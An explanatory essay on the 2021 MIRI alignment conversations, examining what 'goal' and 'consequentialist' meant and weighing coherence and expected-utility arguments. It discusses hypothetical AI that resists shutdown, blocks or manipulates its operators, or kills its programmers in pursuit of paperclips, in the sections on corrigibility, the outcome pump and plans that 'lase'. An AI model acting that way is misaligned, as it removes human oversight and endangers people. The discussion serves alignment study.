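# What "goal" meant in the 2021 MIRI conversations: consequentialist cognition and its critics

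## The 2021 conversations and the words they turned on

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, even once the systems are more capable than their makers. In the autumn of 2021 a group of researchers argued in a chatroom about how hard this is, and they published the logs over the following months. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, opened by calling it "really actually quite extremely difficult". Richard Ngo, from outside MIRI, was less sure. Much of their argument was about whether an AI that can do very hard things must also, in some sense, have goals. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, came to think that the two men were approaching the word "goal" from very different angles.

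By 2021, AI safety had become a respectable subject. In *Practically-A-Book-Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities had safety teams, all reporting slow but encouraging progress, and that Yudkowsky was telling them their clever solutions would fail.

### Who talked, and what they left behind

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two sessions on Discord on 5 and 8 September 2021, with a few spectators reading along. They talked again on 14 September and 4 October. MIRI's index to the series also lists long exchanges with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, mostly about how fast AI will advance. Jaan Tallinn and Soares discussed the nature of AI cognition with Yudkowsky from 18 to 20 September. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, joined last, from 6 to 14 November.

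The first log was public by 16 November 2021. Ngo had spent most of the debate probing Yudkowsky's views, so on 25 September he circulated a statement of his own, which MIRI's blog published on 14 December as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo, 2021). Shah's summary of the debate appeared in the podcast edition of his newsletter in January 2022 (Shah, 2022). MIRI announced on 1 March 2022 that the final posts were out, though its blog dates the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), to the next day. Alexander and Yudkowsky had a separate chat later in 2022 and released it in January 2023 as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (Alexander and Yudkowsky, 2023).

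Rob Bensinger notes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited the series. The editors made only light changes, fixing typos and a handful of confusing sentences, moving some messages for clarity, and removing the names of people who did not want to appear. The text is still close to what the participants typed. They answer questions an hour late or in a different session, and they try out definitions and drop them.

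The participants also wrote summaries between sessions, and these are often more exact than the chat. Ngo set out both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected him in the margin. Ngo had written that current alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected to "will" because he was describing where present work was heading, and people could still change that. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted the sentence. The same day, Yudkowsky made several similar corrections to Ngo's summary of the second session. He wanted "by default" added to the claim that a powerful search process is general. Ngo also had him saying that no training method would produce a certain safe kind of AI, and he replied that he meant the methods people would think of first, in the short time available.

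These corrections change what counts as a rebuttal. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that very little is impossible in principle. He remarked that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. To contradict him, a critic would therefore have to show that the first systems people build are likely to be both clever and harmless, not just that such a system is possible.

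In a note dated 6 November, added before publication, Yudkowsky asked people to write that he gave a particular reply or tried a particular counterargument, not that his "main idea" or "key point" was such and such. He said he tells different people different things, depending on where each of them gets stuck. Readers can check his replies in the log, but they would have to guess at his main idea, and in his experience such guesses are often wrong.

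### How an argument about safety became an argument about goals

Ngo began by asking what sort of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment hard. Yudkowsky replied by describing what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and reason across domains as people do, and it could be scaled up until it was dangerous. In the best case, he thought, only a few actors would have the technology for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would scale it up far enough to destroy the world.

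So somebody has to use the interval to prevent this. Yudkowsky called an action large enough to do so a *pivotal act*. As far as he could tell, humans couldn't perform one unaided, so it would take an AI, which would have to do it without killing everyone. His stock example was to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He added that this was a stand-in of roughly the right power, that it would be harder to align than what he really had in mind, and that he did not plan to do it.

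Ngo agreed to work within this picture without fully accepting it. He said that the framing "builds in doom by default" and that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics. He later offered two candidates of his own. One was to monitor AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce demonstrations of the danger that would frighten the key decision-makers into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring was either politically unrealistic or too weak. He classed the persuasion as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing one could ask of an AI. Ngo did not pursue the point because he thought that he, and probably Yudkowsky too, had more to contribute on cognition than on geopolitics. They had therefore not agreed on how much an AI would have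 to accomplish, and much of what they then said about goals depends on this.

Ngo had first proposed that the pivotal act be a breakthrough in alignment research. This seemed less dangerous to him because it involves "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". He suggested that people might be able to build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less "agentic". He immediately admitted that the word was underspecified. In his written summary, he roughly defined an agentic system as one that has large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

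Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, however the comments in the code describe the task. He granted Ngo that one might well build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic, and said he would drop everything else to pursue this if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would by itself save the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs, and he did not think alignment research resembled one. During the break, Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky's real disagreement might be over whether a system capable of a pivotal act would, without serious technical effort to prevent it, be using its outputs to steer the future. Ngo agreed that this mattered for alignment research and perhaps some other pivotal acts, though not for all of them.

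Both men kept returning to the example of a *language model*, a program that predicts which piece of text comes next and writes by making that prediction over and over. Developers train one by *gradient descent*. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, score its predictions on some text, calculate how a small change to each number would alter the score, shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Because nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, reading the source code doesn't show whether it contains anything like a goal.

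GPT-3, the celebrated language model OpenAI had released in 2020, could handle a range of reasoning tasks that nobody had programmed into it, but it lost coherence over longer stretches of text. Ngo counted this as evidence that a system can reason without being agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated environments before they could reason at all. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a vast number of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers to it would not produce a true AGI, and that the lack of agency Ngo had noticed was a sign of what was missing. GPT-3's behaviour was little help in deciding between their views, since both men would have expected a modestly capable, unagentic system at that stage.

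Goals also matter because they affect whether an AI can be shut down. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not try to influence whether they do. An AI that blocks its shutdown button is not corrigible, and neither is one that manipulates people into pressing it. Yudkowsky recalled a workshop where people spent several days proposing corrigible designs, and every design was rejected. He took this as a sign that corrigibility conflicts with being good at bringing about outcomes.

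### Where "consequentialist" came from

Yudkowsky called the dangerous ingredient "consequentialism", by which he meant, roughly, a search for actions that produce a chosen outcome. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation, one commenter asked whether this was a new use of an old term. Another thought Yudkowsky had coined it, and traced it to a blog post of 13 November 2007.

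*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compared the ways in which living things come to act as if they knew what leads to what. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, because the food turns to fat, the fat lasts the winter, and the squirrel survives to mate. No squirrel could follow that chain, but natural selection shaped squirrels that eat anyway, because the ones that did so left more descendants. Selection depends on the real consequences of behavior, and it took a great many generations and deaths. Reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats actions that were followed by a reward, is far quicker, but the animal still learns nothing until the reward arrives, whereas a brain that could accurately imagine the consequences would not have to wait.

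His example of such imagining was a chimpanzee experiment, which he credited to Döhl (1970). The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A separate series of five boxes leads to no food. The chimpanzee then chooses between two keys, one of which starts the series that ends in food. Neither key opens the food box, so if the arrangement is new, the animal cannot choose on the basis of past reward. It has to start from the food box, find the box that holds its key, and work back to one of the two keys on offer. Yudkowsky reported that chimpanzees can learn to do this, and he called it "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action". He did not say how many animals or trials were involved. He also said that he knew of no species outside the primates that could do it, and a commenter proposed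 whales, dolphins, crows and octopuses.

The next day Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, used the idea to explain why people do not simply want as many descendants as possible. An animal with no appetite would still eat if it valued reproduction and knew that starving animals do not reproduce. Evolution could not build that animal, because no early brain could follow the reasoning. It built brains that found sugar and sex rewarding, and when human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get sugar and sex. On this account, the ability to plan can serve whatever ends the brain already has. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives a more everyday example. A man who wants chocolate pockets his car keys so he can drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he no longer has a reason to make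 the drive or take the keys.

Yudkowsky's term is distinct from the ethical theory that philosophers call consequentialism, which holds that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The commenter who traced the term explained that the moral theory is about what one *should* base actions on, while Yudkowsky's term describes what a thinker *does* base them on. A burglar who cases a house for a week is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense whatever he believes about right and wrong, while a utilitarian philosopher who is very bad at planning is only weakly one. Ngo also used a term from ethics on the first day, when he suggested that "something like deontology", acting by rules or duties, might be a natural way for minds to work. By the end of the session he had withdrawn the wording as far too general.

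Yudkowsky did not regard the concept as the centre of his view. When Ngo's summary called it the core concept that people have trouble grasping, he changed "the" to "a" and wrote that he had not spent much time talking about it until people started arguing. In 2008 he had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI abilities would grow, because that was the point Hanson disputed. Later, he said, people "got stuck on generalizing the concept I refer to as consequentialism", so he explained that instead. Ngo asked him what role the concept did play, if not a central one. Soares wrote in his notes from the same day that Yudkowsky saw these as obvious background facts, and that the conversation lingered on them because many people around him disagreed. The concept could still be important to his argument. In MIRI's one-paragraph account of the first log, Yudkowsky argues that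 alignment is hard because every pivotal act that looks workable to him requires consequentialism, and that argument depends on the concept even if he did not wish to dwell on it.

### What "does the AI have a goal?" can ask

The question can be about which outcomes an AI's plans produce. Suppose a route-finding program prints directions, and a driver who follows them reaches the airport despite roadworks and a closed bridge. In what may be called the *planning sense*, reaching the airport is the goal of those directions because it is the outcome they reliably produce, regardless of what generated them.

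The same question can also be about a goal in the *pursuit sense*, an aim that a system uses to choose its own actions in the situation it is actually in. The route-finder does not have this kind of goal. If the driver switches it off and goes to the beach instead of the airport, it does nothing to bring him back.

The question may also be about what the system's preferences concern. An *outcome preference* ranks options by the later states of the world they lead to, as when the route-finder picks the road that gets the driver there soonest. A *conduct preference* ranks them by something else, such as what kind of act an option is or whether it obeys an instruction, as when the route-finder avoids toll roads because the driver said so, however late he arrives. Ngo had raised this possibility on the first day, when he said that a mind's rough goal might as plausibly be "obedience" as making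 paperclips. The route-finder has a goal in the planning sense but not in the pursuit sense, and its preferences may concern outcomes or conduct, depending on how its makers wrote the rule for ranking roads.

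## Yudkowsky's sense: a search for actions that produce a chosen outcome

About half an hour into the first session, Yudkowsky defined the thing he was worried about without naming it. His usual names for it had confused people, he said, so he described a kind of problem instead. The solver can choose among many inputs. One function turns each input into a result, another gives the result a score, and the solver searches for an input whose result scores high. Later that day he described reality as a complicated function in which an input only makes various results more or less probable. Together, the two remarks in the Ngo and Yudkowsky log come to a short formula:

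choose *a* to maximise Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × S(*o*)

Here *a* is an action or a plan of actions, and *o* is an outcome. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the solver does *a*, and S(*o*) is the outcome's score. Σₒ means that the products of probability and score are added up over every possible outcome. The solver takes the action with the largest total. Yudkowsky asked only for a high score, so a solver that finds a very good action but misses the best one still fits.

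Suppose a baker has to get a wedding cake across town. He gives 10 points to a cake that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a ruined one.

| | On time | Late | Ruined | Total if "late" scores 4 | Total if "late" scores 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Motorcycle | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Train | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The motorcycle's total is 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 × 0, or 8.0, which beats the van's 7.6. If the couple don't mind waiting and a late cake scores 6, the van wins with 8.4. Only the scores have changed, not the traffic or the method of search. The same method would find the surest way to ruin the cake if a ruined cake scored highest.

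The probabilities can be the baker's own estimates or the true chances. The Arbital article *Consequentialist cognition*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, defines consequentialist reasoning in terms of estimates, as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. But in 2021 Yudkowsky also applied the idea to things that make no forecasts, and for these the probabilities can only be the true chances.

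### Different starting points, the same result

Ngo brought the formula up again at the start of the second session. Yudkowsky worried that people mistake a crisp formula for the whole idea, much as an inventor might think his engine is exempt from thermodynamics because it isn't the idealised engine in the textbook. So he offered a test that needs no formula: a human placed in different environments gets food in each of them. He described this as "Different initial conditions, same output!" and concluded that something inside the human must in effect be searching for muscle movements that end in food.

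A toy case, also invented, shows how the test works. Two robots take turns in a corridor twelve squares long and two squares wide, with a charger on the last square of the upper row and a box on the seventh square of the lower row. Each robot gets ten trials in the upper row, one starting from each square except the seventh and the last. One robot follows a fixed routine: it tries to roll right eleven times and stays put whenever something is in the way. The other uses an up-to-date map to work out the shortest open route to the charger.

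Both robots reach the charger in all ten trials. The fixed routine succeeds because the end wall happens to stop the robot in the right place. If someone moves the box to the seventh square of the upper row, the routine gets stuck behind it from six of the starting squares and reaches the charger from the other four. The planner goes around the box through the lower row and still reaches the charger in all ten trials.

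Moving the box revealed a difference between the two robots that varying the starting square did not. If someone also blocked the lower row, the planner would be down to four as well. So whether a system passes Yudkowsky's test depends on how widely one varies the conditions, and passing is a matter of degree.

### Where the search is in a cat

Ngo's first doubt was about the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in. Its work is impressive, but he would have called it pattern recognition rather than a search for high scores. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. He named the motor cortex and the cerebellum as the parts of a cat that have to find the movements that catch the mouse. The visual cortex may run small searches to work out what is in front of the cat, but these are not aimed at catching mice.

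Ngo then suggested that most of the consequentialism must lie strictly between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly over the anatomy, though he admitted he was rusty on it. He also distrusted looking for consequentialism in particular parts of the brain, because someone who inspected a brain neuron by neuron might find none in any of them. As far as he had read, cats do not obviously imagine plans that cross from one domain to another. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure may adjust many little parts of its brain. On the next hunt, those parts respond as adjusted, like entries in a table, without needing to search at that moment. They all help catch the mouse because earlier catches and misses tuned them to do so. On this view, if a miss leaves the visual cortex unchanged, the visual cortex is not part of the mouse-catching loop.

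On this account, much of the cat's search took place during its earlier hunts. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky and his co-authors call such cases pseudoconsequentialist. One of their examples is a program that learns to play the video game Pong by reinforcement. It may not predict what will happen if it moves the paddle, and may just repeat what it did before it last won. While the game stays the same, one can more or less treat its moves as happening because they will win. If someone changes the game, the program is like the fixed routine after the box has moved.

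A reader commenting on *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI* complained that safety researchers had invented their own vocabulary. The reader translated "consequentialist agent" as, mostly, "model-based RL agent", a program that learns how its environment works and uses this model to choose actions that earn reward. This translation fits the baker and the robot with the map, but not the Pong player or much of the cat's behavior, so it is narrower than what Yudkowsky meant in 2021.

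Ngo took this to mean that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning, the same three that Yudkowsky had compared in 2007. Yudkowsky did not accept "levels" and replied that reinforcement learning and planning are two kinds of local rule that evolution produced. Ngo's summary called evolution one source of consequentialism in living things, and Yudkowsky changed this to the ultimate source.

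Evolution has no foresight, though it can look as if it does, as when a squirrel eats nuts and so survives the winter. Arbital illustrates the lack of foresight with birth control: natural selection did not immediately adjust when people started using it.

### The time machine and the poem

Yudkowsky came to see intelligence as efficiently finding actions that lead to outcomes high in a preference ordering. Human intelligence and evolution had not been enough to give him this general idea. He told Ngo that he understood it when he wrote an unpublished story about time travel in a universe that has to be consistent. The traveller's actions in the past had to bring about exactly the experiences that would lead him to take those actions. This requirement alone led to an elaborate series of events. For example, the people who built the time machine died, because if they had lived they would not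 have let him go back.

Ngo recognised the idea from the *outcome pump*, a mindless device that Yudkowsky had imagined in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so a person who sets it to "heads" and flips a coin will see heads. The user can also give each outcome a different chance of a reset. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds on a fair coin go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of not triggering a reset, then rescales the products to add up to one.

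In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. He sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. The pump has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam kills the user before he can press it. If he forbids explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the story as evidence that he thought a superintelligence could not understand human values. He says the story is about how complicated those values are, and so about how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

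The explosion depends on how the user sets the pump. The pump starts from ordinary probabilities, so if it were set merely to reset time until the mother was outside, it would favour the most likely way out, which might well be rescue by a firefighter. It would favour a freak explosion only if the reward for extra distance were steep enough to outweigh the explosion's low probability. The formula at the start of this section is more extreme than a pump on a mild setting because it always selects the action with the highest total.

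The pump mattered to the argument with Ngo because it doesn't think. Yudkowsky had asked people to picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that acts only to increase the number of paperclips, as a broken time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and the machine needs no malice to act on it. He conceded that a superintelligence would be far weaker than such a machine, which could pick winning lottery numbers. But he argued that if a person can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, we should expect a strong superintelligence to get at least that many. He meant the comparison to stop people from quietly assuming that the AI would be stupid. When Ngo called the pump a particularly helpful thought experiment in his summary, Yudkowsky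 changed this to "attempted explanatory" and added that he didn't think most readers had understood it.

The pump shows that something can produce dangerous outputs without anything resembling a wish. But the pump selects its outputs thoroughly only by stipulation, so the story is not evidence that any machine people are likely to build will select its outputs as thoroughly.

Ngo gave the example of writing a poem line by line. He may plan only a few words ahead, yet the whole poem, even a long one, ends up highly optimised. He asked if this was a central case of planning. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that to see why alignment is hard, one should think about the strength of the search rather than the details of the planning. But Ngo thought of search as considering many possibilities, whereas the poet may have considered only a couple. He asked whether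 Yudkowsky accepted Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. Roughly, selection compares many candidates and keeps the best, while control steers a single attempt as it unfolds. Ngo's example of control was a footballer dribbling a ball down the field, and he asked whether that counted as search too.

Yudkowsky's next messages were about the paperclip time machine, and he did not say whether dribbling counts, but his treatment of the cat suggests that it does. A good footballer gets the ball past defenders who move differently every time, using small touches tuned by years of practice. The poet's next word likewise comes from habits formed by reading and rewriting, and the poet did much of the comparing of candidate words while forming those habits. This answer stretches "search" to cover a lifetime of practice. It also ignores a difference that Ngo had reason to care about,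 which is that someone who compares whole plans can find one that nobody has tried, while habits mostly lead to the kinds of result that shaped them.

### Soares puts it in terms of plans

Soares thought some of this had not been understood, and on 12 September he restated it in his own words. He warned that he might be wrong about what Yudkowsky meant. His first heading was "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition".

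Soares asked Ngo to imagine a plan that supposedly brings wealth and acclaim to whoever carries it out, by founding a start-up. The plan might be bad and the company might fail. But if it succeeds virtually every time, whatever competitors do, it must contain ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course, such as general methods for assessing rivals and exploiting their weaknesses. Soares found such a plan scary wherever it came from, and one can see the danger without believing that its author pursues objectives in the real world. He added that in practice nobody would hand over the plan as a single document. His sense of "plan" also covers an AI that replans as events unfold, and an AI working in a loop with people who re-evaluate each step. This is another reason to think that the footballer counts.

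Even if the consequentialism is in the plan, something has to search for that plan. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about the same debate, one speaker asks the other to think about all the possible plans for curing cancer, and points out that he is only listing plans and has not mentioned any agent that chooses or acts. He says the hard part is choosing. Plans that work are rare among possible plans, so a person who finds one on his desk can infer that a search took place somewhere. An AI may have run the search a moment ago, or it may have happened during the AI's training, or in the lives of the people whose writing the AI learned from. Soares is right, in his heading, that one can judge the plan without knowing which. A safety engineer would still want to know, because an AI that ran the search itself can run it again on a new problem.

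The second heading was "If a plan is good enough to work, it's pretty consequentialist in practice". Soares contrasted such a plan with the one GPT-3 would produce if asked to save the world, which would have little detail. If someone forced the details out of a big language model, the plan would fail. It would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that undo one another, like trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. He was describing the language models of 2021, but the example illustrates a bad plan whatever later models can do.

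In a plan that works, the steps help one another. Soares compared such a plan to a laser, an image Yudkowsky had used on 8 September for a chain of reasoning in which every step agrees with the rest even though no mechanism enforces the agreement throughout. An ordinary lamp sends light in all directions, but the photons in a laser travel in step and in the same direction, so the beam can hit a small target a long way off. A clumsy plan is like the lamp, while a plan that can force history into a narrow band has to "lase". Soares stressed that we can be fairly confident a powerful plan is directed at something, but not that it is directed at something good.

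He then apologetically stretched the comparison. A beam must refocus in fog and find its way around mirrors to reach a distant target, and a good plan similarly corrects for obstacles. Yudkowsky quoted this passage and wrote "GOOD ANALOGY", because to him it also conveyed why such a plan would tend to resist being shut down.

Soares also gave the example of someone trying to picture a maze. The picture will match the real maze only insofar as the person adds walls where the evidence points to walls. He said this should feel almost tautological, and so should the link between working plans and consequentialism. But if that link is nearly a tautology, one may wonder how much anyone can learn about AI from it.

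### Is anything not consequentialist?

Yudkowsky's sense of "goal" clearly excludes some things. He agreed that a cat's visual cortex does something quite different from the whole cat. A start-up plan that fails does not steer events to wealth and acclaim, and a person twitching at random on the ground is not steering at all.

A thermostat is a harder case. It turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 degrees and off when it reads above, and over a winter it brings the room to the same temperature from many different starting points. It passes the test in a small way, though the searching was done by an engineer, not by the thermostat. Arbital gives the similar example of an air conditioner, which people picked out of all possible machines because running it would produce cold air. The thermostat works only in a very narrow range of conditions. If there is a candle under the sensor,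 the heating stays off while the room freezes.

A river does not pass, even though rain from all over a valley ends up in the same sea and the water spills around a landslide that blocks the channel. The water only moves downhill from wherever it is, so it will sit in a hollow behind a low bank with the sea on the other side, where a planner trying to reach the sea would climb the bank. The river's course also wasn't selected because it led to the sea. Past catches explain why the cat pounces as it does, and the prospect of cold air explains why the air conditioner has a compressor, but gravity and the shape of the ground explain the river's course without any mention of where it ends up. The thermostat does pass, but only barely, and because of the engineer.

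The more serious worry is that the definition can be made to fit anything. If S gives a score of 1 to every future in which a rock lies still and 0 to all others, the rock gets the highest possible score by lying still. Any behaviour can be made to score highest in the same way, by writing it into the outcome. If consequentialism only requires that some scoring function exists, everything is consequentialist and the word is useless.

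Parts of the debate invite the objection that this sense of consequentialism covers all conduct. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex is about which objects it recognises. Yudkowsky answered that this was asking for "nonwet water". He said the consequentialism was in the work rather than in the system doing it, and that a time machine with no mind could do the same work, because a plan is a path through time. He then imagined someone proposing plans that don't end in a high score on any function. He replied that such a person would lie on the ground twitching, because anyone who prefers the result of their plan to the result of random movement is already steering towards what they prefer. This argument is too broad. Someone who keeps a promise also prefers that to twitching, and if "having kept the promise"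 counts as an outcome, any conduct would qualify as consequentialist.

Later in the session, Ngo complained more broadly that Yudkowsky was deferring too much to one very high-level abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that this might be what not understanding an abstraction feels like from the inside. He may be right, but people could defend any abstraction the same way, including a bad one.

A better reply, most of which is already in Yudkowsky's examples, is to name the outcome in advance, without mentioning the behaviour that is supposed to produce it, and then change the conditions and count how often the outcome still occurs. In the corridor example the outcome was "at the charger", and either robot could have failed to get there. The rock does badly on this test because it does nothing to return to where it was if someone kicks it or puts it on a slope. Thermodynamics also applies to every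 engine, and it is still informative because it rules some engines out.

Goals in this sense also support predictions. Arbital gives the example of a person playing chess against someone much stronger. The weaker player can't say what the next move will be, but can be fairly sure that it will help the opponent win. With a fixed routine, the moves are easy to predict but the outcome is harder to predict, because it depends on the obstacles. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also claimed that once a program plays far above human level, no description of its style will predict its moves better than the fact that they win. A reader asked about two superhuman programs, one daring and one defensive, that an expert could tell apart by watching them play. These programs would be consistent with the claim if their styles only affected choices between moves that win equally well. A program would be a counterexample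 only if it chose a daring move when a duller one was more likely to win.

"Nonwet water" makes sense as a remark about requests. Someone who asks for a plan that will reach a difficult result under many conditions has asked for something that steers towards that result, even if the planner is called a mere adviser. It doesn't follow that the planner itself wants anything, a point Ngo pressed by asking about a planner that only handles hypothetical situations. The remark also leaves open how wide a range of conditions a useful plan has to work in. A thermostat works in a narrow range and is harmless, while Soares's start-up plan works against nearly everything its competitors could do.

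## Coherence and expected utility as support for the concept

Counting how often a system reaches an outcome shows whether that system steers, but doesn't explain why capable systems in general would steer towards anything. Yudkowsky expected them to because of *coherence*. A system's choices are coherent when they don't work against one another, so that no series of trades leaves it worse off by its own standards.

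Towards the end of the second session, Ngo asked how much depends on an AI reasoning explicitly about utility functions, the scores that decision theorists attach to outcomes. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, Yudkowsky replied that explicit reflection may come later, and that the earlier pressure comes from tasks so difficult that you need to "stop stepping on your own feet". He gave the example of a cat walking across a room without tripping over itself. When Ngo's summary suggested that people become more consequentialist once they know about utility functions, Yudkowsky said this has very little effect, because humans are so bad at reflecting on themselves.

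Yudkowsky's ideal was *expected utility*, the probability-weighted total that the baker worked out for each vehicle. A cat doesn't calculate this total, and he thought it didn't need to. In the arithmetical reasoning he compared to a laser, nobody can check the statements against infinitely many numbers, but if each step is valid, the conclusion is true of all of them. He thought that many small habits of not undoing one's own work similarly add up to an imperfect approximation of expected utility. Training that stops a system from wasting apples pushes its parts towards that structure. He said people had occasionally looked for another ideal, but a dozen mathematical results pointed to this one.

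### A trade that loses an orange

The simplest case of incoherence in the log is the trade Soares used to illustrate a clumsy plan. Suppose a stallholder has twenty oranges and will trade five oranges for two apples, but also two apples for four oranges. The first swap leaves her with fifteen oranges and two apples, and the second leaves her with nineteen oranges and no apples. A customer can keep repeating both swaps, and she loses one orange each round. After sixteen rounds she has four oranges left, too few to trade for two more apples.

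Her swaps imply different prices. When she gives five oranges for two apples, she treats an apple as worth at least two and a half oranges, but when she gives two apples for four oranges, she treats it as worth at most two. She would stop losing oranges if she settled on a single price. At three oranges per apple, she would make only the first swap, and at one orange per apple, only the second.

So she needs a steady price to avoid the loop, but it doesn't have to be any particular price. And losing an orange is a mistake only if the trader cares about nothing except the fruit left at the end. A painter might give five oranges for two apples in the morning, paint a picture of them, and trade them back for four oranges in the evening. He also ends up an orange short, but he had the apples for the day and may think that was worth an orange.

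Yudkowsky worked through several such cases in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital. In one, Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert buys the transplant but not the machine, he could save more people by moving the money. Once he has made every such improvement, he will look as if he had put a price on a life. For example, he might have bought every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, except those too big for his budget, and none that costs more than $600,000. He need not have a price in mind, and may even find the idea repugnant and just move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

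This also answers a complaint that exasperated Yudkowsky in the log. People told him that a theorem can recover a unique utility function only from infinitely many choices, so the theorem is irrelevant to anyone who makes finitely many. Robert's choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. We can't tell which price he uses, if he uses either, but that doesn't make his budget less consistent.

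### What the best-known theorem assumes

None of these trades involves chance. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result that does in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. The ranking has to meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
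- **Transitivity:** if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- **Independence:** if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a given chance of L, and otherwise N, to the same chance of M, and otherwise N.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.

With finitely many outcomes, a ranking meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that

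the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when Σₒ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σₒ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

Here L(*o*) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome *o*. As with temperature scales, one can change the zero point and the unit of *u* without changing the ranking. The numbers serve the same purpose as the baker's scores. But the theorem starts from the agent's existing ranking and proves only that suitable numbers exist, not that anything searches for high-scoring actions.

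Trading arguments support some of these conditions better than others. Yudkowsky argues for transitivity with the example of a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The man has a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less.

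For independence, Yudkowsky adapted a famous experiment, the Allais paradox:

| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1B | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 2A | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | 0 | 55% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most people in a separate group prefer 2B to 2A. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility *a* and $5 million have utility *b*. The first preference requires *a* > 0.9*b*. The second requires 0.45*b* > 0.5*a*, which is the same as 0.9*b* > *a*.

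To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky gives the player a switch set to A and announces a coin flip. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she is now choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her one penny on heads and two on tails.

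But she loses money only if she fails to look ahead. If she knows that she will switch back after tails, she can see that paying the first penny gains her nothing, so she can keep it. She then loses no money, even though her preferences still violate independence.

The argument from trades supports continuity even less. A man who always takes the option with the lower risk of death, and considers money only when the risks are equal, violates continuity because no sum is worth even the tiniest extra risk to him. He may live absurdly, but he can rank any two options and his rankings never run in a circle, so he won't pay for a series of trades that returns him to where he began.

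The probabilities need an argument as well. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If someone offers this person 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails in return for one apple, they will value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore accept, and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

### Shah: any behaviour maximises something

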